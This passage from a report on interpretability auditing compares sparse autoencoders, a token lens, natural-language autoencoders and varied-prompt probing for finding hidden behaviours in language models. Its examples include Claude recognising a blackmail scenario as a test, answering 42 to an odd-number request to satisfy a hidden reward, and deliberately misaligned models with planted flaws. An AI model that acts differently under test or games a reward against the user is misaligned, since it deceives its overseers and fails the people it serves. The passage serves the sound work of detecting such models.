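| Sparse autoencoder | Costly training and a description of each feature | The description is wrong or missing |
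| Activation oracle | Training to answer questions about activations | It invents an answer |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Training two models together | It invents details |
| Varied prompts | Only the model's answers | No prompt brings out the behaviour |

An auditor with a million sparse autoencoder features needs a way to find the ones that matter, and the texts that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature whose top texts were about nuclear physics, a graph-algorithms conference and the Hubble constant, which suggests a feature for technical writing. But its top tokens under the lens were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the texts turned out to be hoaxes or otherwise implausible. With the feature suppressed, Claude called the blackmail scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28, which supports the token-based description.

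However, describing features by the tokens they promote limits the descriptions to what single tokens can express. Most features lack concentrated token scores, and for a feature like the section-header one, the top tokens are uninformative. An auditor could still measure such a feature's direction or steer with it, but might never choose it from the list. Using both kinds of description would help where one is misleading.

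Oracles and natural-language autoencoders can describe a concept in as many words as it needs. In one comparison, the same AI investigator judged 18 claims about what Claude was processing in six transcripts, using the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder. The lens did about as well as the natural-language autoencoder on four transcripts. It did somewhat better overall than the sparse autoencoder, with better results on more claims than it had worse results on.

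The lens was not enough on the other two transcripts. In one, Claude learned that a reward function rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. Claude answered 42. The investigator had to decide whether Claude had recognized that this answer achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator found suggestive but far from conclusive. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the natural-language autoencoder.

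In the other, Claude answered an English message in Russian. One claim was that Claude had represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The lens showed no Russian-related tokens that early, and the investigator rejected the claim. But the answers treated as correct in this comparison came from an earlier study with the natural-language autoencoder, so the test could not show whether the lens had missed a real representation or the autoencoder's description was false.

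Tests on models with planted flaws avoid this problem, because the people who built the models know what the flaw is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators using natural-language autoencoders were better than baselines at finding the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model, and could find it without seeing the model's training data.

The most effective tools in *AuditBench* used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, and did not depend on finding a direction. Several of the benchmark's hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, take a phrase to describe, and asking the models directly does not reveal them. An auditor can still notice such a behaviour in the answers to varied prompts, but only if one of the prompts brings it out.
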